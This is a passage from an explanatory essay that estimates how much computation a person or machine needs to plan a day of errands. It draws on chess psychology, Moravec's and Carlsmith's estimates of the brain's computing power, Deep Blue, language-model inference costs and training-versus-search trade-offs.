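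This result concerns the worst cases as problems grow. It doesn't give the amount of computation needed for a typical problem, or for one with twelve errands, which dynamic programming can solve exactly. Russell and Norvig (2010) point out in *Classical Planning*, a chapter of their AI textbook, that people usually want plans for particular domains, which can be much easier than the worst case.

Their example is an air-cargo company with ten airports, each with five planes and 20 packages, where the goal is to move all the packages at one airport to another. The obvious solution is to load the 20 packages onto one plane, fly it to the other airport, and unload them, which takes 41 steps. Each state allows about 2,000 actions on average, so an unguided search to that depth would cover about 2000^41 possibilities, a number with 136 digits. But a planner with a good rule for estimating its distance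 from the goal can find the solution by examining only a tiny fraction of them.

Searching backwards from the goal can help too. Russell and Norvig imagine a planner that wants to buy one particular book, with ten billion possible ISBNs to choose from. Working forwards, it might have to consider buying each of them, but if it starts from the goal of owning the book, only one purchase is relevant. A person who needs medicine for her dog does much the same when she thinks of the vet without first considering everything else for sale in town.

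The computation needed also depends on whether the plan has to be the best one. For both the air-cargo problem and the blocks world, Russell and Norvig report that finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, while finding some plan takes only polynomial time. Similarly, finding the shortest route through the errands becomes very hard as the list grows, but always going to the nearest remaining errand takes 78 comparisons for twelve stops and often gives an acceptable route.

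To meet the target for the errands, a machine must travel no further on average than local residents do. Residents can't solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly either, so they must be doing something easier when they plan a day.

### What people do

Much of psychologists' evidence on how far people search comes from chess. In research published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot showed chess players prepared positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He proposed that strong players build a tree of possible moves and go over it repeatedly, looking deeper each time. But according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the transcripts showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. The stronger players did place more pieces correctly when he asked them to memorise positions and set them up again.

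In 1973, Chase and Simon added scrambled positions to the memory test. Players were better at rebuilding legal positions than scrambled ones, which suggested that they remember familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". Researchers still disagree about how much of chess skill is pattern recognition and how much is search, and some later experiments found that experts search deeper.

On either view, the number of scenarios is small. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says that a chess program can look along billions of lines of play, while a human player seems to look along "a few dozen lines, if that". This is an expert's impression, given without measurements, but it fits the general finding that expert players examine far fewer positions than programs do.

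People limit the number of scenarios they consider partly by not thinking through unpleasant options. Quentin Huys and colleagues had people plan a series of two-way choices, each winning or losing points. The best route sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. People considered several branches but tended to stop following a branch when they met a large loss, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues. Participants also broke the task into smaller parts. Such pruning saves effort, but in the errands example it would make a person reject any day that begins with a long walk, including the best one.

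Bas van Opheusden and colleagues measured planning depth with a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows by nine columns. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible positions before it ends, so nobody can search it completely. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by counting useful patterns, searches further along the sequences of moves that seem best, and drops poor ones. It also occasionally misses a pattern, as people do. The fitted models searched deeper for experienced players than for novices, and missed fewer patterns. The researchers had to infer depth from the model because different searches can produce the same move.

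Other psychologists have made part of the search visible with a task in which the screen hides the points at 16 locations, and a person clicks a location to reveal its value before choosing one of eight routes. Each click requires a short wait and represents one step of thinking ahead. About 80% of clicks continued a route that looked best so far, compared with about 50% for random clicking. People tended to stop clicking when one route was well ahead of the next best. When the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, and people could click in any order, they usually checked the ends first.

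This task suggests that people adjust their search to the problem, so no single count will fit every decision. It is too small to show how many scenarios a person would consider when planning a day of errands.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found the same kind of adjustment outside the laboratory. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looked best when searching one move ahead and the one that looked best when searching 15 ahead. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as estimated by the deeper search.

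Players took longer when thinking helped more. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move where the deeper search raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than on one where it made no difference. In one-minute games, the gap was about two-thirds of a second. The relationship was weak overall, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 within a player's game, but it was stronger in better players. Russek and colleagues measured time and didn't count the lines players considered. Their results suggest that an average count would hide a lot of variation, because people think very little about most moves and longer about those where thinking helps.

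Some decisions may involve no scenarios at all. Someone who buys the newspaper on the way home every evening, for example, has probably stopped comparing that with buying the newspaper first. In a well-known experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues call the two-step task, people made two choices in a row and sometimes won money. The first choice usually led to one pair of options but occasionally led to another. Someone acting from habit would repeat a first choice that had just paid off, whereas someone planning ahead would consider whether the payoff had followed a rare transition. People did a mixture of both, although researchers now dispute how cleanly the task separates the two.

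### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in around a billion. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

We can turn this into a count with some guesswork. Picking one of the 479,001,600 orders takes about 29 bits. If a person also specified imagined orders at 10 bits per second, she would get through one every three seconds, or about 200 in ten minutes of planning.

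One weak point in the estimate is the guess that people imagine actions at the same speed as they perform them. The estimate also covers only the information relevant to the task. A typist keeps her balance, moves her eyes and adjusts the force of each finger while she types, and none of that is counted in the ten characters.

A more serious objection to this calculation is that the information in a choice doesn't limit the computation behind it. Picking one of 35 chess moves takes about five bits, whether the player picks at random or examines a billion positions first. Zheng and Meister's figure is therefore poor evidence about how much computation planning takes, though it fits other evidence that people consider options slowly.

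### A range for the count

Recordings of brain activity give a more direct estimate of speed. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the brain can replay a sequence of simulated steps 40 to 200 milliseconds apart. They also describe a slower process, at about 800 milliseconds a step, that is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning.

At 800 milliseconds a step, simulating a day with twelve errands takes 9.6 seconds, so a person could simulate about 60 complete days in ten minutes. At 200 milliseconds a step they could simulate 250, and at 40 milliseconds, 1,250. Trying every order of the errands would take 146 years at the slowest speed and more than seven at the fastest. These figures assume that people simulate errands at speeds measured in much simpler tasks, and that they spend the whole ten minutes simulating. The RAND subject spent part of his time reading the map, and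 he usually changed one piece of the day instead of imagining it all again.

A defensible estimate for a person planning the errands is about 10 to 1,000 complete scenarios, with 100 as a reasonable middle value. The range for the job offer is probably similar or a little higher. If the person deciding on the offer thought about it for an hour a day all week, and each imagined future had twelve steps, she would get through about 2,600 futures at the conscious speed.

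A machine may need more scenarios than a person if it is worse at guessing which ones are worth considering. For the errands, a million is a generous upper limit, because dynamic programming can find the exact best order in fewer steps when only travel time matters. The first illustration of the requirement formula used a million scenarios, so it was at the top of the range. Using 100 instead would lower the requirement by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings.

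These counts include only the scenarios a person notices. The brain might be evaluating thousands of others unconsciously and bringing only the best few to awareness. But even a thousand unconscious searches running at once, each at the fastest replay speed, would evaluate only about 1.25 million scenarios in ten minutes, which is close to the upper limit already allowed for the machine.

There is also evidence against a large hidden search. Russell points out that grandmasters sometimes miss simple combinations of three to five moves, which a broad unconscious search should usually catch. Russek and colleagues note in a review of earlier research that players of all standards tend to choose better moves when they have more time. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which counting backwards while choosing a move harmed experts' play more than novices'. Counting takes up conscious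 attention, so it shouldn't affect play much if the important search were unconscious.

The objection is stronger if it concerns how people choose and judge scenarios. When the RAND subject noticed that the newsstand was on his way, a process he couldn't have reported had already picked it out from everything else on the map. AlphaGo's trained networks show how much this kind of judgement can do. According to Russell, the program still plays at a professional level when it is limited to looking one move ahead.

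The computation for this unconscious work of suggesting and judging a scenario is part of the computation per scenario. Adding it to the number of scenarios as well would count it twice. Planning can therefore take a lot of computation even if the count is only 100, because each scenario may use a large part of what a brain can do in several seconds.

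## Using the brain as a yardstick

A forecaster can put an upper limit on the computation a person uses to plan without knowing how many scenarios the person considers or how much computation each one takes. If someone plans her errands in ten minutes, and a computer running at R FLOP/s can do everything a brain does, then 600 seconds on that computer, or 600 × R FLOP, is enough to plan the errands. This limit includes any planning she did unconsciously.

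If the machine gets the same thinking time as the person, it needs a speed of R for every decision. The errands and the job offer then require different amounts of total computation but the same speed. Finding R is the hard part, and published figures for it differ by a factor of more than a billion.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and he had spent years writing robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina divides the image into about a million tiny regions. In each one it checks about ten times a second for an edge (a boundary between light and dark) or for motion. In his experience, efficient software needs at least 100 computer instructions for each check. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, combined these figures as follows:

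1,000,000 regions × 10 checks a second = 10 million detections a second

10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

1,000 MIPS × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to 100 million

The 75,000 is the ratio of the human brain's weight, about 1,500 grams, to the weight of the retina's processing circuitry, about 0.02 grams. Multiplying the retina's estimated computation by this ratio gives 10^14 instructions a second, or very roughly 10^14 FLOP/s.

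Scaling by weight is the weakest step. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) scaled by volume, which gave a factor of 100,000 and the same rounded answer. But the same chapter puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would give a factor of only 1,000, or one million MIPS for the whole brain. In a 2020 review of such estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith found that reasonable ways of scaling up give factors from 1,000 to a million. Applied to Moravec's retina figure, those factors give 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

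The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where moving objects will be, adapts to changes in light, and signals when something it predicted fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher estimate, because the networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

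Moravec estimated the computation needed by efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, rather than by simulations of individual neurons. His total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one, since a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time.

### Moravec's four generations of robots

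Moravec didn't think a useful robot needed as much computation as a whole human brain. He described four generations of robots and compared each to an animal. The last column, which applies them to the errands, is only an illustration.

| Generation | Speed | Animal | Main ability | On the day of errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does chores it has programs for | Follows a fixed route and gets stuck if the vet is shut |
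| Second | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from success and failure | Finds a better route over many weeks |
| Third | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses in simulations | Tries out the day before leaving |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons abstractly and generalises | Could also think through the job offer |

Moravec allowed the third generation 5 × 10^12 instructions a second, a twentieth of his figure for a human. This is the closest thing to a published estimate for everyday planning. He wanted the third generation's simulations to cover physical facts such as weight and texture, cultural facts such as where an object belongs, and psychological facts such as what people want and believe. Planning the errands takes all three, because the planner has to know that lettuce wilts, which shop sells fan belts and whether a friend will mind moving lunch.

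This number is less reliable than the retina calculation. Moravec doesn't say how many simulations the robot would run or how much computation each would take. He compares the robot to a monkey, and by his conversion from brain mass to computing power, 5 million MIPS corresponds to a brain of about 75 grams. Monkeys may well rehearse actions in their heads, but that doesn't show that a monkey-sized brain could plan twelve errands around a lunch date. The errands problem also requires some abilities that Moravec assigns to fourth-generation robots, which add reasoning programs descended from software that already scheduled routes in the 1990s. A range of 5 million to 100 million MIPS therefore represents Moravec's view better than either figure alone.

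### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating R. He gives most weight to a method that starts with the brain's parts. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives:

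10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses a second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike covers a simple model in which the spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's activity. The allowance of 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith also budgets between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. Over 10^11 neurons, this gives the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His best guess is that learning fits within that range too. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little because they are mostly slower, less precisely aimed or less common.

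The largest uncertainty about firing decisions is how much computation happens inside a single neuron. Carlsmith discusses work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

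Carlsmith doesn't accept the higher figure as a requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might be enough, and something that takes a great deal of computation to predict, such as a hurricane, isn't necessarily doing that much useful computation.

One can also argue for a lower estimate. With 10^14 synapses, one spike a second and one FLOP per spike, the total is 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as Moravec's estimate. Even this may be too high if programmers come to understand what the neurons achieve and write code that does it directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. This argument is weakened by the fact that nobody yet knows which details of neurons matter. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986,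 but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and he gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Many earlier estimates fall between 10^12 and 10^17, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most come from multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate and would share any error in that method.

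### Three other estimates

A second method is to take a program that does part of the brain's job and scale up its computation. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that classifies images, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Suppose the network would need 100 times more computation to be as good as a person, and that recognition occupies between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the brain. Matching the whole brain would then take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Varying the assumptions gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but in his Open Philanthropy summary Carlsmith calls the two crucial inputs "very made-up".

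AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain's communication rather than its arithmetic, because moving data in large computers often takes more effort than calculating with it. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of network links along which a computer can pass information each second. If synapses are the brain's links, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second give 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. A brain with the same ratio would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

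AI Impacts multiplies synapses by firing rate, as Carlsmith does, although it presents its approach as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. It adds only a ratio of computation to communication, which reflects how engineers balanced a few supercomputers and may have little to do with brains. The communication estimate is therefore a poor reason to raise Carlsmith's range.

Physics provides a much looser limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain may work in ways that erase fewer bits, so this isn't a strict limit, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than this.

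### A budget for one decision

The budget for a decision is the rate multiplied by the thinking time. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a minute of thought comes to 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The last column divides the errands budget by 100, the middle value for the number of scenarios a person considers in ten minutes.

| Assumed rate (FLOP/s) | One minute | Ten minutes, for the errands | Each of 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
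| 5 × 10^12 (Moravec's third generation) | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^13 |
| 10^14 (Moravec's human figure) | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 10^17 (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^17 |

An hour a day for a week on the job offer would come to 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP at the central rate.

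Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. At one doubling every two years, a forecast using the high end would give a date about 27 years later than one using the low end. If 10^21 FLOP/s turned out to be necessary, the date would be another 27 years later.

The first illustration of the requirement formula used 10^9 FLOP per scenario. If a person considers only 100 scenarios, the brain budget allows 6 × 10^15 FLOP for each, six million times as much. Either a scenario takes far more computation than in the illustration, or planning uses only a small part of the brain's budget.

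### Planning with part of a brain

While a person plans, her brain also keeps her upright, processes sound and controls her breathing. If planning uses only part of the brain's computation, R falls in proportion. Moravec's third generation amounts to a large reduction of this kind. At one doubling every two years, using a twentieth of the human figure makes the projected date eight to nine years earlier.

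No one has measured how much of the brain planning uses, so the right discount is unknown. The share could be large, because someone imagining her day may use vision to picture the route, memory to recall opening hours and social judgement to guess how her friend will react. Carlsmith also reports that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources almost as efficiently as possible. If planning is one of them, neither a discount nor better software will lower the figure much.

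The brain is certainly not efficient at one part of the errands problem, putting the twelve stops in the best order. Dynamic programming needs only about six million operations to do this. Ten minutes of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s is about 100 billion times as many operations. Moravec made the same point about arithmetic, where people use billions of neurons for minutes to do what a few hundred could do in milliseconds if suitably rewired.

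He argued that evolution did not select for skill at calculation but improved recognition and navigation over hundreds of millions of years. By the same reasoning, the brain is probably a poor guide to the computation needed to order the stops, but a better guide to the computation needed for the world model. The world model is likely to take most of the computation, so the yardstick is still useful for everyday planning.

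An estimate of the brain's computation only shows how much is enough. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that a bridge can be built with that many bricks, but a better design might use fewer.

### Running the planner on real chips

Carlsmith's main method counts computation only for spikes that occur, and most synapses carry no spike at any given moment. Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying large, full tables of numbers, so they fall far short of those speeds when most entries are zero. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, at least 1,000 times the number of spikes. That would put the requirement at or above the top of Carlsmith's range.

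Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, so he warns that his figures don't show which real computers could match a person. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to Moravec's figure for a whole brain. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so storing 10^14 bytes would take more than 4,000 such cards.

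These problems are most serious for a machine that copies the brain synapse by synapse, which a planner doesn't have to do. The brain's visual areas have separate edge-detecting circuits for each part of the scene, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Idle synapses are also less of a problem for Moravec's estimate, because his 100 instructions per detection came from vision software on ordinary computers and so already included the inefficiency of real machines, at least for the retina.

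### Training is extra

An estimate based on the brain covers the computation needed to run a planner, but not to train it. According to Carlsmith, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played about five million games against itself during training.

Moravec proposed giving every robot a copy of a trained system, but someone still has to do the training once, and the brain gives only a loose idea of how much computation that takes. Twenty years of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, ten million times the computation in a minute of thought. This estimate leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before those twenty years began.

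OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which it released in 2020. That is half of the brain's twenty-year total, yet GPT-3.5, a later model in the same series, solved none of the 360 formal planning tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test. A developer can therefore train a model with about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, and the model may still be unable to plan.

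## Measuring the cost on machines that plan

Nobody has measured how much computation a brain uses to imagine one day of errands. Machines are easier to study because engineers know how many operations the chips perform and can count the steps in a search. The computation per scenario varies enormously. A large language model uses something like 10^14 FLOP to write out one day of errands, while the chess computer Deep Blue used at most about 40,000 instructions on each position.

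### One scenario in a language model

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers it learned in training, and its *active* parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. In many large models, only a fraction of the parameters are active. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. The model therefore performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

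Suppose a planner has 10^11 active parameters and describes a complete day in 500 tokens, or about 40 for each errand. (Both numbers are illustrations.) Then one scenario takes:

2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP

| Scenarios for the twelve errands | Source of the count | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | Three areas, planned separately | 8 × 10^15 |
| 100 | Middle estimate for a person | 10^16 |
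| 1,000,000 | Generous upper limit for a machine | 10^20 |
| 479,001,600 | Every possible order | 5 × 10^22 |

The first total is a little too high, because 72 of the 78 evaluations cover only four stops. If those evaluations take a third as many tokens, that total falls to 3 × 10^15. The last total, for planning one afternoon's errands, is about a sixth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

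With 100 scenarios, the language model uses a sixtieth of the computation a brain could do in ten minutes at Carlsmith's central rate, and a sixth at Moravec's. That is reasonable agreement for two such different methods, but the agreement depends on the assumed model size and description length. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. Epoch AI's timings for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, imply at most about 9 × 10^10 FLOP per token, less than half the figure used here.

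The length of each scenario's description matters just as much. Forty tokens are enough to say that the florist is ten minutes' walk away and that the flowers have to reach the hospital before visiting hours end, but thinking through how a friend will take being asked to move lunch for the second time this month requires more. A planner that used 5,000 tokens per scenario would need ten times as much computation.

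Predicting the day in pictures would take far more computation. As another illustration, suppose the same model generated one 1,000-token image for each minute of the six and a half hours. One scenario would then take 390,000 tokens and about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, 13 times the brain budget at Carlsmith's central rate. A person who pictures her day presumably skips most of the minutes.

### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

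Dividing 10^16 FLOP by a chip's advertised speed gives a time that is much too short. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory before they can compute with them.

Epoch AI calculated how long a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips would spend moving parameters and doing arithmetic when running Kimi K2.6. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all of them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. To write 1,000 tokens for a single user, the rack would spend 868 milliseconds moving parameters and about half a millisecond on arithmetic, leaving its arithmetic units idle more than 99.9% of the time.

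Reading a prompt is much more efficient, because the model can process all its tokens together. Companies also improve efficiency by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters can then produce a token for each user. In Epoch AI's calculation, when each request includes 8,000 tokens of input, the rack's total output rises until about 870 people are using it, at which point arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000 tokens of input, this happens at about 130 users.

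A planner can use the same method to consider many scenarios. By Epoch AI's figures, writing 100 scenarios in parallel takes only about 6% longer than writing one. The time saving is probably smaller for a model like Kimi K2.6, because it doesn't need to read most of its parameters when writing a single text.

Real systems are slower than this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, Epoch AI estimated that the rack would produce about 400,000 tokens, or 800 errand scenarios, a second. At that rate, the rack would take about a week to write out every possible order of the twelve errands.

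An individual user gets only a small share of that output. Epoch AI assumes that people expect at least 35 tokens a second, and at that speed one scenario takes 14 seconds. Writing 100 scenarios in sequence takes 24 minutes, so a planner with a hundred seconds to plan the day would have to write them in parallel. If the vet then closes early and the planner has ten seconds to revise the route, it can write only 350 tokens in a single stream, too few for one full-day scenario. The delay comes mainly from memory, so faster arithmetic would hardly help, and forecasting dates from FLOP/s alone would leave this delay out.

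### Deep Blue

Deep Blue examined a huge number of scenarios and used very little computation on each. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the machine's designer, reports that Deep Blue had 480 custom chips that each examined 2 to 2.5 million chess positions a second. The whole machine sustained about 200 million positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports a lower average of 126 million for the longer searches in the 1997 match against Kasparov, with a maximum of 330 million.

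Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, that is up to 8 trillion instructions a second, or 8 million MIPS. Moravec put Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, which implies about 15,000 instructions per position at the same speed.

IBM's web page *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as only 11.38 billion FLOP/s. This figure probably counts just the general-purpose processors, because the chess chips generated and scored moves instead of doing floating-point arithmetic. Using it as an estimate of the computation needed for champion-level chess would give a number too low by a factor of 260 to 700.

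Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move. At 40,000 instructions per position, a move took about 1.6 × 10^15 instructions, roughly a sixth of what the language model uses for 100 errand scenarios. So the two planners use broadly similar amounts of computation per decision, but Deep Blue spread it over 400 million times as many scenarios.

Even Deep Blue searched selectively. In three minutes it could look about 12 half-moves ahead along every line (a half-move is one move by one player), but it followed forcing lines, such as a series of threats, to a depth of about 40. Like other chess programs, it also played out captures before it scored a position. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program that played out captures was as strong as one that searched four half-moves deeper without doing so. Searching four half-moves deeper can multiply the number of positions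 by a thousand, whereas playing out captures usually multiplies it by only two to four. This one rule about which lines to continue was therefore worth at least a 250-fold increase in computing power.

The first version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov in 1996 by four games to two. Campbell and colleagues say they then considered its search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on how it evaluated positions. They raised the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Hsu adds that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team preferred to add chess knowledge. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1997 victory came from better evaluation.

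### Moravec's argument from chess

Moravec (1998) argued in *Robot* that the match supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was 3% of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 3%. A machine with 3% of a brain's power, all of it devoted to chess, should then play about as well as Kasparov, as Deep Blue did.

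This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second instead of 10^14, the match implies an efficiency of 0.3%, which sounds no less plausible. Using Hsu's 8 million MIPS with Moravec's brain estimate gives 8%. The implied efficiency also depends on the program. If a better program matched Kasparov with a hundredth of Deep Blue's computation, the same argument would put him at 0.03%, though his brain would not have changed. The match does show that a machine can reach the top human level at one kind of planning with less computation than most estimates give for the whole brain.

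*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the July 1997 issue of the computer magazine BYTE, describes Deep Blue's 100 million moves a second as an advantage of 33 million to 1 over Kasparov, which implies that he considered about three moves a second. That rate falls between the slow and fast speeds at which the brain seems to simulate steps. It comes to 540 moves in three minutes, though de Groot found that even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. If Kasparov did consider 540 moves, Deep Blue still examined more than 70 million times as many positions.

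If Kasparov's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, he had about 3 × 10^14 FLOP for each move he considered, roughly 8 billion times what Deep Blue used per position. He would have used much of that computation to recognise which few moves were worth considering.

### Learned judgement in place of search

Later programs learned this kind of recognition. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed after AlphaGo, learned board games by playing against itself. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a neural network guides AlphaZero's search by judging positions and suggesting moves, much as in AlphaGo.

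The suggestions reduce the branching factor, and the judgements reduce the planning depth, because the program can assess a position without playing the game to the end. A planner with similar training could tell that a morning spent at the florist, the vet and the newsstand is a good start to the day, without planning the afternoon. AlphaGo's strength when looking only one move ahead suggests that, with enough training, a planner may need hardly any search.

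*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes on boards from three by three to nine by nine, and saved copies at many stages of their training. He played the copies against each other to rate them, and checked the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine.

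Next, Jones took some of the agents for the largest board and varied how many positions, called nodes, they could search before each move, from 1 to 512. More search made an agent stronger, up to a limit. He found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well. This held until the agent reached the minimum of one node per move.

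Suppose a planner needs a million scenarios to plan the errands. If the same rate held, 100 times as much training would reduce that by a factor of 15 × 15 = 225, to about 4,400, and 10,000 times as much would reduce it to about 20. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to errands. The Hex agents were given exact rules for what each move leads to, whereas an errand planner also has to learn its world model.

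Jones was surprised by how easily training could substitute for search, because he had expected search to need much less compute. His explanation is that search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to prepare the agent for every position it might meet.

We can also use this to estimate when extra training reduces total computation. Suppose training a planner takes 10^24 FLOP and planning one day of errands takes 10^16. Ten times as much training would add 9 × 10^24 FLOP and, at Jones's rate, reduce the computation for each day's plan by about 9 × 10^15. The reductions would equal the added training after about a billion plans. A company making daily plans for a hundred million people would reach that number in ten days. A planner for one household would never reach it, so it would use less computation overall with the original training and more search.

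Jones's results also show that the number of possible scenarios can matter little to a well-trained planner. A cell on the board can be empty or hold a piece of either colour, so a three-by-three board has at most 3^9, or about 20,000, arrangements, and a nine-by-nine board has at most 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38. The training compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, or roughly 120,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the increase in the number of arrangements.

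The agents also used very little computation per scenario. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) analyses one of Jones's smaller agents and gives about 4.12 million FLOP per node. At the 64 nodes per search that Jones used in training, a move would take about 2.6 × 10^8 FLOP.

### Reasoning models

The same trade-off now matters for language models. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Developers train it largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. In the errands example, the working would contain the search for a good order. The model might try one order, find that it leaves the vegetables in a bag all afternoon, and change it.

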